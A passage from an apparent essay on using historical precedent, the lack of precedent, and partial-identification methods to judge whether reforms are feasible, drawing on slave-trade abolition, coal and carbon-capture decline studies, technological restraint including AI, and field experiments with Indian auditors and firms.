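- what mechanisms produced the past result, and what conditions helped them to work;
- what mechanisms could produce the proposed result, and what conditions they would need;
- how far the mechanisms and conditions in the two cases match.

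They do not object to the Appeal to History if it is shorthand for all this. In that form, though, the case for feasibility rests on the causal analysis, and the bare fact of success adds very little.

The demand comes from an earlier paper, *Demands of Justice, Feasible Alternatives, and the Need for Causal Analysis*, in which Wiens (2012) argues that anyone who calls an institutional reform feasible has to explain what keeps the present arrangements in place, what process would introduce the reform, and how the two would interact. This requires explaining how a cause produces its effect, not just stating that it does. "Bad weather reduces attendance at outdoor sports" is a causal statement, but an analysis would explain whether people prefer to stay at home in the rain or cannot get through on flooded roads. The difference matters in practice because better drainage would help only if flooded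 roads were keeping people away.

Wiens's main example is another of Pogge's proposals, the Global Resources Dividend, which would tax natural resources to help the world's poor. A charge of $3 on each barrel of oil would raise about $90 billion, or 0.14% of the world's annual output, and would add about seven cents to a gallon of petrol. Wiens accepts these figures but thinks they show only that the dividend is affordable. Governments would still have to agree to it, and research on international cooperation suggests this would be difficult. Repeated dealings between states make an agreement easier to enforce, but states that expect to be bound by it have more reason to hold out for better terms, especially when a lot of money is at stake. Importers would dislike the higher price of oil, and exporters would worry about demand.

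Pogge replies that the dividend serves every state's long-term interest in security. Wiens answers that politicians mostly care about staying in office, and that proposals for a carbon tax and a tax on currency trading have met heavy resistance for years despite similar long-term benefits. He claims only that Pogge would have to explain why the dividend would fare better than those taxes, not that the dividend is infeasible.

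### The British slave trade

Pogge moves directly from the Manchester petition to the end of Britain's part in the slave trade. But Parliament rejected or delayed several attempts to ban the British trade in the 1790s, and did not ban it until 1807, twenty years after the petition. In 1806 it stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which supporters could defend as a blow against Britain's enemies in the war with France. Lord Grenville, who favoured abolition, became prime minister that year after William Pitt died in office, and he introduced the final bill in the House of Lords.

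Several explanations fit this sequence. The petitions may have persuaded members of Parliament that the public cared about the issue. The war provided a non-moral argument for restricting the trade, and Grenville's new government was willing to push a bill through. Britain's Caribbean colonies may also have already been in economic decline, which would have made the trade cheaper to give up, though historians disagree about this. We cannot tell from the dates alone which explanation is right, and each implies something different about what today's reformers would need.

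They also have different implications for whether abolition was a fluke. If it depended on Pitt dying when he did, abolition *in 1807* was fragile. But abolition at some point in the early nineteenth century might not have been, because a campaign that had already lasted twenty years could have waited for the next sympathetic government. Alkemade had only one chance, so he is a good counterexample to a universal claim but a poor model for political change, which usually involves many attempts over a long time.

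Pogge's steel town resembles Manchester in that citizens of both ask their own legislature to give up income for the benefit of people abroad who cannot vote there. The comparison is fairly good if they only want the United States to cut its tariffs, because Congress could do that by passing a law, much as Parliament banned the British slave trade. It is much worse if they want something like the resources dividend, because dozens of governments with conflicting interests would have to agree, and voters in one country cannot bring that about by pressing their own legislature. Wiens counts other actors' resistance as a barrier to feasibility, but does not let an agent use its own reluctance as an excuse.

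Hague's comparison has a similar problem. The 1807 act ended the British trade, but ships from other countries went on carrying slaves across the Atlantic for decades. Suppressing the rest took treaties and naval patrols. That longer effort is a better precedent for ending sexual violence in war, since both require the cooperation of many governments. But anyone who relies on it needs to explain how Britain got other states to comply, and the Manchester petition is little help in explaining that.

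### From one actor to another

The same comparison is necessary when one institution's success is supposed to show what another can do at the same time. Southwood and Wiens show how easily this goes wrong with the example of a professor who has several hopeless doctoral students and one brilliant one, Brunhilde. It is no fluke if *one of the students* gets a job in a top department, because Brunhilde probably will, but it would be a fluke if Anton, one of the hopeless ones, got one. Similarly, "hospitals can publish their death rates" may be true of hospitals as a group but false of a particular small hospital.

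One hospital's success is evidence that another could do the same if the second has or can get what the success depended on, even if the two differ in other ways. Suppose a hospital was able to publish its death rate because it hired a database coordinator, performed enough operations for the rate to be meaningful, and had legal permission to release the figures. A second hospital needs some way to get each of these, but it doesn't need the same number of beds. If it is better placed than the first on all three, the evidence is stronger than if the two were identical. So success at a poorly equipped institution is often better evidence of what others can do than success at a leading one.

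The two hospitals may also differ in what they did earlier. E-International Relations' *Political Feasibility* describes path dependence, in which an option is open only to those who took a particular step before. The surgeons' society, for example, requires four years of data, so a hospital that started keeping records last year cannot yet appear in the public reports, even if its staff and budget match those of a hospital that can.

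Sometimes the first success changes the conditions for the next attempt. A hospital that writes software for preparing its data can make publication easier for other hospitals by sharing the software. But if it hires the only experienced coordinator in the region, publication becomes harder for the others.

The first hospital may have had an unusually determined director. Whether the second hospital shares that motivation matters for predicting whether it will publish, but not for judging whether it would succeed if it tried.

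Repeated success helps mainly by making luck a less plausible explanation. If a method works only 1% of the time, the chance that three independent attempts all succeed is one in a million. But three hospitals that belong to the same chain and use the same consultant are not really independent, and their success may depend on something that other hospitals lack. Success by dissimilar institutions is more useful because it shows which advantages are unnecessary. If a small rural hospital and a large teaching hospital both publish their results, publishing does not require great size or a university's budget.

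The hospitals that joined the society's public reports on children's heart surgery after 2015 are probably better evidence of what other hospitals could do than the first 25, which may have found publishing easiest. But all the participants volunteered, belonged to the same registry and used the same statistical method, so their success is weak evidence about a hospital that has never kept registry data, or one that publishes only because the law forces it to.

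## Does the lack of a precedent show that something is infeasible?

How strongly the lack of a precedent suggests that something is infeasible depends mostly on how many actors have tried it. Opponents of a new law often treat the fact that no firm or government has ever done what it would require as proof that nobody can.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

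p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After three attempts that all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on a method's success rate is 63%, so the method could still work more often than not. The bound is about 10% after 30 failures, falls below 1% only after 299, and never reaches zero.

A forecaster who knows nothing else and wants a best guess rather than a bound might use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record. The rule gives the next attempt a one in 32 chance of success after 30 straight failures, and a one in five chance after three.

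When none of 30 firms has done something, only the firms that tried are evidence about the success rate. If four tried, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is 53%, and if none tried, there is no bound. Counting all 30 firms limits only the chance that a firm both tries and succeeds, which can be close to zero because few firms try, even if every attempt would work.

The lack of a precedent is good evidence of infeasibility only if people have made serious attempts and, as with repeated successes, those attempts were reasonably independent. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939, according to Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*. Around 1930, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. People had noticed similar effects of moulds and plants many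 times over thousands of years. The lack of such a drug by 1938 was still weak evidence that one was infeasible, because hardly anyone had tried to make one.

### Precedents for speed

For many policies, the question is how fast something can happen, rather than whether it can. Climate researchers have developed the most systematic way of using precedent to answer it.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, collects computer scenarios of how the world might limit warming. A scenario only has to be consistent with its model's equations and assumptions, so it can show coal plants closing faster than any country has ever closed them.

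Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, define feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions". In their example, it is feasible for Anna to cross a lake because she has a boat and is learning to sail. Whether she is likely to cross also depends on whether she needs something on the other side. Like the conditional account, this definition leaves Anna's motivation out of feasibility.

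Other people's motivation is harder to classify, and for Jewell and Cherp the classification depends on whom the assessment advises. One study they discuss found that American businesses and consumers would tolerate a carbon price of only about a hundredth of the estimated damage from emissions. The study was written for policymakers, so it took public resistance as given and assumed that policymakers could choose freely. That seems right for advice to policymakers, but a verdict of "feasible" reached this way does not hold for readers who must take the policymakers' reluctance as given.

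Jewell and Cherp borrow the distinction between the inside view and the outside view from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Someone taking the inside view studies the plan and its obstacles, while someone taking the outside view ignores most of the details and asks how similar cases turned out. Listing more obstacles does not necessarily correct the optimism of the inside view, because a more detailed story can seem more likely.

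A "feasibility space" is meant to combine the two views. Researchers first specify the target, including its size, place and date. They then look for past changes that involved similar causes, called reference cases, and measure their results and the conditions at the time. Finally, they plot the target and the reference cases on the same axes. If many cases lie near the target or beyond it, the target has good precedents.

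Choosing the reference cases takes judgement, and Jewell and Cherp admit that no algorithm can do it. Researchers have compared electric vehicles with diesel engines, and hydrogen production with nuclear weapons and high-speed railways. If they search broadly enough, they will find a precedent for almost any speed of change, but they may find none if they search narrowly.

### How fast countries have given up coal and gas

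In *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021) looked for precedents for the coal and gas declines in the IPCC's 1.5 °C scenarios. They used electricity data from 1960 to 2018 for 105 countries, five world regions and the whole world.

To make the cases comparable, they divided the fall in a fuel's output over ten years by the average size of the whole electricity system:

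decline = (output at end − output at start) ÷ average total supply

If a fuel provides 5% of a country's electricity and its output halves, the decline on this measure is about 2.5% rather than 50%. This is sensible because replacing a minor fuel is a small task. The analysis also smoothed out yearly fluctuations and excluded declines that fully reversed within ten years.

Declines were much slower in large systems:

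| Size of system (annual supply) | Fastest ten-year declines, as a share of total supply |
|---|---|
| Under 50 TWh | 10 of the 11 declines above 30%, including Denmark's in 2007–2017 |
| 100 to 1,000 TWh | Almost all below 25%; British coal fell by 30% in 2007–2017 |
| Single countries over 1,000 TWh | Rarely above 10%; American coal fell by 19% in 2008–2018 |
| The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Coal fell by 11% in 2008–2018 |
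| The world | Oil fell by 5% in 1977–1987 |

To compare past declines with the scenarios, they kept the 43 declines of more than 5% in systems above 100 TWh, roughly the size of Norway's. They plotted each decline against the change in electricity demand, since a country with growing demand has to build more replacement plants. They also assumed that a precedent for something difficult is a precedent for anything easier. If a fuel once fell by 12% while demand grew by 17%, that also counts as a precedent for a fall of 6% under the same growth.

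The resulting map has four zones. The first has many precedents, and the second has a few, all from systems smaller than 600 TWh. The third has none. The fourth contains only former Soviet countries, where fuel use fell because their economies collapsed.

Coal in Asia was the hardest case. About half of the scenarios required it to decline faster than any of the 43 precedents. In the 35 scenarios that allow little or no temporary overshoot of 1.5 °C, the median decline for 2020 to 2030 was 31%, and 23 of the 35 had no precedent. The closest precedent of similar size is the OECD's decline of 11%, which took place while demand grew by 1%, whereas the scenarios had Asian demand growing by a median of 27%. Asia's coal plants were also younger, averaging 12 years old, compared with 31 for the OECD's when its decline began.

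The OECD's own targets looked easier to meet. Half of the 69 scenarios for OECD coal had many precedents, and nearly all the rest had a few. For gas, precedents were rare or absent for between a third and a half of the scenarios for the Middle East and Africa, and for about two-thirds of those for the former Soviet region.

"No precedent" here means no precedent in a large system. Ten small countries cut a fuel by more than 30%, but Vinichenko and colleagues excluded them because the smallest region in the scenarios is more than 15 times their size cut-off. But a large region consists of many smaller systems, and if each did what Denmark did, the total would fall just as fast. Doing this everywhere at once would be difficult because cheap gas, weak demand and old plants may not occur in every country in the same decade. Countries acting at the same time might also compete for the same equipment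 and engineers. These are good reasons to expect large regions to be slower, but they don't show that large regions have to be.

The pattern could also be a statistical artefact, because there are many more small systems than large ones, and the fastest of many cases will usually be faster than the fastest of a few. The researchers tested for this and concluded that sample size alone does not explain the difference. Even so, the record cannot establish a tight limit, because it contains very few cases as large as Asia and they overlap (American and British coal is part of the OECD's).

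A more serious problem is that the data record only declines, so the empty part of the map doesn't show whether governments tried to close their coal plants in ten years and failed, or never considered it. Few governments of large, fast-growing economies had much reason to try before 2018. The map is therefore good evidence that the scenarios require something new, which is roughly what the researchers claim when they say the target will be difficult.

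### Counting the plans that failed

Carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and puts it underground, has a record of failures as well. Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, found that developers never built 88% of the capacity they planned between 1972 and 2018. If every plan in the first big wave had succeeded, the world's capacity would have reached about 0.27 billion tonnes a year, but the actual figure was 0.04 billion.

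Developers' plans as of 2022 would bring capacity to 0.34 billion tonnes by 2030 if they all succeeded. If they failed at the historical rate, it would reach 0.07 billion. For an optimistic case, the researchers assumed that plans would double by 2025 and that only 45% would fail, the failure rate of early American nuclear plants. This gives 0.37 billion tonnes, which they call the upper feasible bound for 2030. The median 1.5 °C scenario needs 0.9 billion, and the median 2 °C scenario needs 0.3 billion.

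New technologies grow differently as they mature, so Kazlou and colleagues used other comparisons for later decades. For the 2030s, they used the yearly growth of nuclear, wind and solar power when each had a similar share of its market. For after 2040, they used the largest yearly additions those technologies achieved, relative to the size of the market. Only 10% of the 1.5 °C and 2 °C scenarios stayed within all the limits.

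That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If no plans fail and carbon capture grows as fast as the equipment that removes sulphur from power-station smoke did, about half of the scenarios pass. The researchers consider this highly unrealistic, because carbon capture also needs pipelines and storage sites and costs more to build. They add that even the growth of nuclear power may be too generous a comparison, since the oil crises of the 1970s gave governments a reason to build it quickly.

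This is much better evidence than a list of countries that have never done something, because someone at least intended to build each planned project. But announcing a project is only a weak attempt to build it. The 88% presumably includes projects that investors dropped when prices or subsidies changed, as well as projects that engineers could not get to work. It is a reasonable starting point for predicting how many of today's plans will succeed under similar policies. It is weaker evidence of how many *could* succeed if a government were determined to pay for them, so "upper feasible bound" seems too strong a name for the 0.37 billion.

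### Do past rates only reflect past effort?

Critics of these comparisons object that the future will differ from the past. Governments may adopt stronger climate policies, renewable energy may get cheaper, and poor countries may skip the dirty technologies that rich ones used.

Jewell and Cherp reply that similar forces affected earlier energy transitions. Governments pushed for those transitions, costs fell, and poor countries adopted advanced technologies. Vested interests and weak institutions also slowed the transitions, as they probably will again. Jewell and Cherp say critics need to explain why the *combined* result will be different next time. They also concede that the dispute has no obvious solution.

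The reply works against anyone who only lists favourable trends. It is weaker against someone who claims that governments will try much harder than before, because past policies may not have come close to the limit of what was possible. The best evidence about that limit comes from periods when governments were highly motivated. After the oil crises, France, Japan and other countries quickly cut their oil use by building nuclear plants or burning other fuels, and these declines are among the fastest in large energy systems. A scenario with a much faster decline therefore requires either more determination than governments showed in the 1970s or better substitutes. Better substitutes are quite possible, given that earlier forecasts missed the fall in the cost of solar power.

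British coal gives some idea of how far the limits can move. Before 2007, no system above 100 TWh had cut a fuel by 30% of its supply within ten years, so a researcher drawing the same map then would have found no precedent for the coming decline in British coal. But Britain beat earlier large systems by only a modest margin, and its coal industry had already been shrinking for about three decades. A limit drawn from precedent can therefore be approximately right even if a later case exceeds it.

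Jewell's more recent research is partly about prediction. *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures*, a 2026 interview for the Falling Walls science prize, described her as developing "most-likely technology projections" as well as methods for judging feasibility. Past rates are better suited to making projections than to judging feasibility, because a projection is supposed to include how hard people are likely to try.

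### Alternatives that left no record

The climate studies at least have numbers for what happened. When people considered an option and rejected it, there may be nothing to measure.

The American sociologist Barrington Moore examined such a case, which he called a suppressed historical alternative, in *Injustice* (1978). When the German monarchy fell in November 1918, the Social Democrats took over the government. Their leaders kept the old officer corps and relied on right-wing volunteer units to put down left-wing revolts. In March 1920 some of those units marched on Berlin and briefly drove the government out. Moore argues that the leaders could have built armed forces loyal to the republic and begun wider reforms while their opponents were weak.

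Since the leaders didn't try to build a new army, there is no failed attempt to count as evidence. The evidence has to come from what was available to them at the time. In December 1918 a national congress of workers' and soldiers' councils, most of whose delegates were Social Democrats, voted for a people's militia with elected officers. So a different army had support, and there was an organisation that could have pressed for it. But the leaders feared hunger, civil war and an Allied invasion, and the army's commanders threatened to resign. A case like this can show that leaders could have chosen an option, but it is much harder to establish whether a new army would have held together.

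The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects technological examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. For centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The sawmills are a particularly clear example because the lack of a precedent had nothing to do with capability.

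Governments have also considered technologies and then given them up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, and the ten-gigaton bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller was never built. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered ended without a weapon.

If a government could have built a weapon and chose not to, it is a mistake to infer from the weapon's absence that nobody could build it. The government's choice is also a counterexample to the claim that people have never held back from a useful technology and therefore cannot.

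Maas thinks that people underestimate how common restraint is. Weapons that were never built get much less attention than new ones. Some decisions not to build a technology remain secret or were never written down. In other cases, nobody has reason to suspect that a technology was ever an option, because it doesn't exist today. Even when historians know about a decision, they may assume that the technology would not have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it.

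This is a convincing argument that any list of cases is too short. But we can't infer the rate of restraint from it, because that also depends on how often people considered restraint and went ahead anyway. Southwood and Wiens's objection about uncounted failures also applies here. The nuclear programmes are the most useful of his examples because historians can at least attempt a complete list. But some states, such as South Korea and Taiwan, gave up their programmes under pressure from a powerful ally, which is weak evidence about what a state would do without such pressure.

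Several of the other cases may not be examples of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to culture, since buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Batteries may instead have been too heavy and held too little energy. The two explanations are hard to separate, because short range helped make electric cars unsuitable for touring, and weak demand gave firms less reason to improve batteries. British dairies used electric milk floats for decades, but this fits both explanations, because milk rounds are short and dairies had no reason to care whether their vans looked masculine. If batteries were the main problem, electric cars could not yet compete, and their failure is not evidence about restraint.

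Maas accepts part of this. He says governments seem to have dropped some technologies because they thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of infighting. Concern about risk, treaties or public opinion was decisive in only a few cases. He also doubts that the record applies easily to artificial intelligence. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, earned nothing in the meantime, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public. In 2022 he thought these features were weak or absent in AI.

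### Is restraint ordinary?

Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, goes further and argues that slowing a technology down is common. Her examples include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning, which she thinks are valuable and which people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and then agreed on rules for resuming them. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

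She wrote this four years before OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, partly in reply to people who thought slowing AI was hopeless. One of them, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, had argued that regulation would fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. The vaccine ban is a good answer to this argument, since it held back something that might have saved many lives.

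It is less clear how much difference the restraint made. There was still no licensed strep A vaccine in the early 2020s, well over a decade after the ban ended, so the science must also have been difficult. Grace says she is guessing at the economic value of these technologies, and notes that chemical and biological weapons may not be very useful.

Some of her examples also involve technologies that were restrained in some places and grew rapidly in others. Fracking is rare in much of Europe, but in the United States it produced enough cheap gas to replace a good deal of coal. France built nuclear plants very quickly while other countries were turning against them. These cases show that a government can hold back a valuable technology within its own borders, but not that every country could do so at once, which would be necessary if a single developer could do the damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky,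 another AI safety researcher, made this objection in 2022 when he predicted that if two cautious developers stopped, a third would build a dangerous system perhaps a year later.

Grace's best precedent for restraint is human genetic modification. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided it, even though it might make them more competitive. As far as she knows, they never explicitly agreed to avoid it. When a scientist in China edited the genes of embryos that became babies, a court there sent him to prison. This suggests that restraint can spread without a treaty. But few people wanted to edit embryos, and nobody could make a fortune from it quickly, so it is a weaker precedent for restraining a technology that earns a lot of money.

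I would therefore be going beyond the evidence to call restraint *typical*.

 The list does refute the claim that restraint never happens, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds when the rewards are large.

### When silence is informative

Finding no precedent matters if a precedent would probably have turned up had the thing been feasible. Suppose each of n actors has a chance t of trying, an attempt has a chance s of succeeding, and an investigator has a chance r of learning about a success. The chance of finding nothing is then:

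P(no known success) = (1 − t × s × r)^n

Suppose 30 firms could each try a safeguard that works in half of all attempts. If each firm has a 2% chance of trying it and only half of the successes become known, there is an 86% chance that an investigator will find no successful case. The lack of a precedent is then almost no evidence about whether the safeguard works. If each firm has a 50% chance of trying it and 90% of the successes become known, the chance of finding no successful case falls to about one in 2,000, so the lack of a precedent is strong evidence against the safeguard.

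Perpetual motion machines are an extreme example of the second kind. Inventors have tried to build them for centuries, and a working one would have made its inventor rich and famous. Even if we knew no physics, the lack of a working machine would be good evidence that nobody can build one.

Restraint is usually closer to the 2% case. A firm has a reason to advertise a product it develops, but when it drops a dangerous project, the only record may be the minutes of a meeting, which its lawyers would rather keep private. A lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence that restraint is infeasible than that an invention is.

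Conditions also have to be similar for past failures to show that something is infeasible now. Failed attempts to sell electric cars in 1910 are weak evidence about whether electric cars with modern batteries can sell, however many firms tried. Failures are more informative when the obstacle that caused them remains, as it may for carbon capture projects that still lack pipelines and storage sites.

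If an industry says that none of its 30 firms has ever adopted a safeguard, a legislature can go beyond the public record and ask each firm whether anyone proposed the safeguard, how much money and staff the firm gave to trying it, and why the firm stopped.

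## How can lack of motivation be told apart from lack of capability?

If 10% of the firms in an industry have adopted a safeguard, it may be that 10% tried and all of those succeeded, or that every firm tried and 10% succeeded. The formula is the same as for the chicken dance:

P(do) = P(try) × P(succeed | try)

Both stories give 10%, and so do many combinations in between, such as half the firms trying and a fifth of those succeeding. But they imply very different things about a new law. If a law made every firm try, adoption would rise to 100% in the first case and stay at 10% in the second, where the law would punish nine firms in ten for something they cannot do. (This assumes that the law affects only whether firms try. Some laws also change what firms are able to do.)

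Econometricians call this an identification problem. Data identify an explanation if, together with stated assumptions, they rule out the competing explanations. A larger survey would not help, because asking 10,000 firms instead of 100 only gives a more precise estimate of a number that both explanations predict. The legislature needs a different kind of data or an assumption it can defend.

### Worst and best cases

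Suppose the legislature asks every firm whether it tried, and learns that 30% tried and that 10% of all firms succeeded. A third of the attempts therefore worked. Nobody knows how the other 70% of firms would have done. At worst they would all have failed, and at best they would all have succeeded:

lowest rate = 0.30 × 1/3 + 0.70 × 0 = 10%

highest rate = 0.30 × 1/3 + 0.70 × 1 = 80%

So if every firm had tried, between 10% and 80% would have succeeded. In 1990, the economist Charles Manski applied worst-case bounds like these to questions about cause and effect. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), a hospital study, gives the same formulas for any yes-or-no outcome and calls them the most conservative of the bounds it uses. The range is always as wide as the share of firms that did not try, so it would be five points if 95% had tried and 100 points if none had.

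Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity "partially identified" when the observed data are compatible with several values of it. Ding notes that the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful. A range of 10% to 80% accurately summarises what the survey shows, though it seems too wide to base a law on. Anyone who wants a narrower range has to state the extra assumptions or data they are using.

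| Added assumption | Success rate if every firm tried |
|---|---|
| None | 10% to 80% |
| The firms that tried would succeed at least as often as the others | 10% to 33% |
| The firms that did not try would succeed at least as often as those that did | 33% to 80% |
| Both groups would succeed equally often | 33% |
| A fifth of all firms, none of which tried, lack equipment that the safeguard requires | 10% to 60% |

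The assumption that the firms that tried are the more capable ones is reasonable if attempts are expensive and managers can roughly predict how they will go. The survey rules out the extreme version of this assumption, in which firms know exactly whether they would succeed and try only if they would, because 20% of the firms tried and failed.

The opposite assumption makes sense if the firms that tried were in trouble, for example because a regulator had pressed the plants with the worst accident records to act. Assuming equal success rates needs a stronger justification, such as a lottery for places in a pilot scheme. The last row requires an engineer to inspect the firms and confirm that they need the equipment and cannot buy it in time.

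Some standard assumptions add no information here, such as the one Ding mentions, that a treatment harms nobody. That assumption often narrows the bounds on a treatment's effect, but a firm that does not try has no chance of succeeding, so we already know that trying cannot make it less likely to succeed.

It is more useful to find something that changes how many firms try but not how capable they are, which econometricians call an instrument. Suppose the survey above comes from one province, and a second province with similar firms threatens to publish the name of every firm that has not tried. In the second province, 60% try and 16% succeed, so the bounds are 16% and 56%. If the firms in the two provinces are equally capable, both ranges must contain the true rate. The legislature can therefore use the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound, following the rule in *Post-Selection Inference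 for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024), which narrows the range to 16%–56%. If it also assumes that the firms that tried were the more capable ones, the range is 16%–27%. The argument would fail if the second province had also sent engineers to help, because its firms would then be more capable.

Guido Imbens, another econometrician, calls Manski's approach "principled and coherent" in *Instrumental Variables* (2014), but worries that researchers who report only the bounds leave out relevant information. In the example, the threat raised the share of firms trying by 30 percentage points and the share succeeding by six. If the threat deterred no firm from trying, one in five of the firms it persuaded to try succeeded. That rate is a good guide to what a similar threat would do elsewhere, but a worse guide to what a law compelling every firm would do, because the law would also bind the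 40% of firms that ignored the threat.

### When the options are unknown

Economists face the reverse problem when they try to infer what people want from what they choose. A customer who buys tea when coffee is available at the same price presumably prefers tea, but we can't infer that from her purchase if the shop had run out of coffee.

Economists working in the tradition of Daniel McFadden, who developed the standard methods in the 1970s, assume that they know which options each person had. In practice they often do not, a point for which Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, cite Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*. A researcher may know which hospital an English patient went to without knowing which ones the patient's doctor offered. The chance of seeing someone choose option c then depends on two unknowns,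 much like the chance of seeing a firm adopt a safeguard:

P(choose c) = Σ P(options are G) × P(choose c | options are G)

The sum runs over every set of options G that the person might have had.

Barseghyan and colleagues distinguish the feasible set (everything on offer) from the choice set (the part of it a person actually chooses from). The choice set may be smaller because she cannot afford some options or never thought of them. The reason matters for feasibility, because she could still have taken an option she never thought of, but not one she could not afford.

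One study used data on 111,890 American households that bought car insurance from one company between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a deductible, the part of a claim that the customer pays, from $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000. On average, a deductible of $250 instead of $500 cost an extra $65 a year. The average household had about a 9% chance of making a claim in a year, so the lower deductible would save it only about $22 a year on average. A household that compared the two and took the $250 deductible must dislike risk strongly, unless it had some other reason. But if the sales agent never quoted the $500 deductible, the choice is weak evidence about the household's attitude to risk.

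The researchers assumed only that each household considered at least three of the five deductibles, rather than all five. They measured dislike of risk by what a household would pay, beyond the expected loss of $100, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. Their 95% confidence interval for the average amount runs from $62 to $307. Two models with specific assumptions about how households came by their options gave averages of about $116 and $213, each with a margin of only a few dollars. The purchases of more than three in four households could be explained only by assuming that they did not consider all five deductibles.

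The study shows that the more precise estimates got their precision from the assumptions about options, not from the purchases. It does not show that those estimates are wrong, because they all lie inside the wide range.

The researchers also point out that if households may have had only one option, the model cannot be tested, because any purchase fits any attitude to risk. The same problem arises with a hospital that may have had no death rates to publish.

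Francesca Molinari's review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that it is risky to assume options and preferences are unrelated, because a person's hidden characteristics may affect both. In organisations the link is probably strong. For example, a hospital whose managers don't care about death rates is less likely to employ a database coordinator, so it will tend to lack both the capability and the motivation to publish. Its managers can then truthfully cite the missing coordinator as a reason for not publishing.

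### Changing the incentive

The most direct way to tell lack of motivation from lack of capability is to change one and hold the other fixed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this by changing incentives in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires certain polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Everyone involved agreed that the audits were unreliable, but this could have been because the auditors were incompetent or because they had no reason to be accurate.

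The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, they changed the auditors' incentives over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'.

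Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles. When the engineers measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance, and the new incentives cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under the old and new systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. A firm has the same staff and skills wherever it works, so the difference did not arise simply because the new scheme attracted better auditors, and lack of skill cannot have been the main reason for the false reports.

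The experiment also raised the auditors' fee to 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, while a full audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so an auditor who took every sample at the old price would have lost money. The researchers estimate that honest work cost about 26,000 rupees more than the usual practice. Pay rose by 21,000, so the higher fee gave auditors little reason to be honest, but it may have let them afford it. The researchers introduced the changes as a single package and say they cannot separate the effects of its parts. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these auditors could report accurately for a realistic fee, but not that they could have done so at the old price.

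The plants' response may be the cleaner test of motivation. Their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The experiment gave them no equipment and saved them only the audit fee, about $480. Evidently, at least some of them had been able to pollute less all along. But some owners may have learned for the first time from an honest audit how much their plants emitted, which would have added to their capability.

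In an organisation, the person who needs the incentive may not be the one who makes the decision. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a way of cutting material for footballs that wastes less of it, and gave it to manufacturers in Sialkot, Pakistan (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017). It would have saved nearly all of them money, but few were using it 15 months later. The cutters earned a fixed amount per piece, and the new method slowed them down at first. The researchers then offered two workers in some of the firms about a month's pay if they could demonstrate the method to the owner. According to Columbia Business School, five of these firms had adopted it after six months, compared with none of the others that already had the technology. The numbers are small, and the demonstrations may have taught the owners something. But the results suggest that a firm can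 fail to use a profitable technology it already has because of how it pays its workers.

### Changing the resources

The reverse test is to give an institution more resources or information while leaving its incentives alone. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues offered free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms. The firms had the same competitors as before and would still keep any extra profit. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year.

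According to the Innovation Growth Lab's database of business policy experiments, quality defects fell by about a third, stocks of materials fell by a sixth, and yearly profit rose by about $325,000. Firms that received only a diagnosis of their problems mostly did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings. This suggests that the firms needed help to correct their problems, not just a list of them.

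The sample was only 17 firms, according to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, but random assignment makes the study much more informative than a survey of the same size. It is harder to say why the firms had not improved their management earlier. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at market prices and would have paid for itself within a year. Bloom and colleagues think the main obstacle was information. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* describes the evidence for this as speculative. It reports that managers had often never heard of the less common practices, and that they knew about simple ones, such as recording defects, but apparently doubted that these would raise profits.

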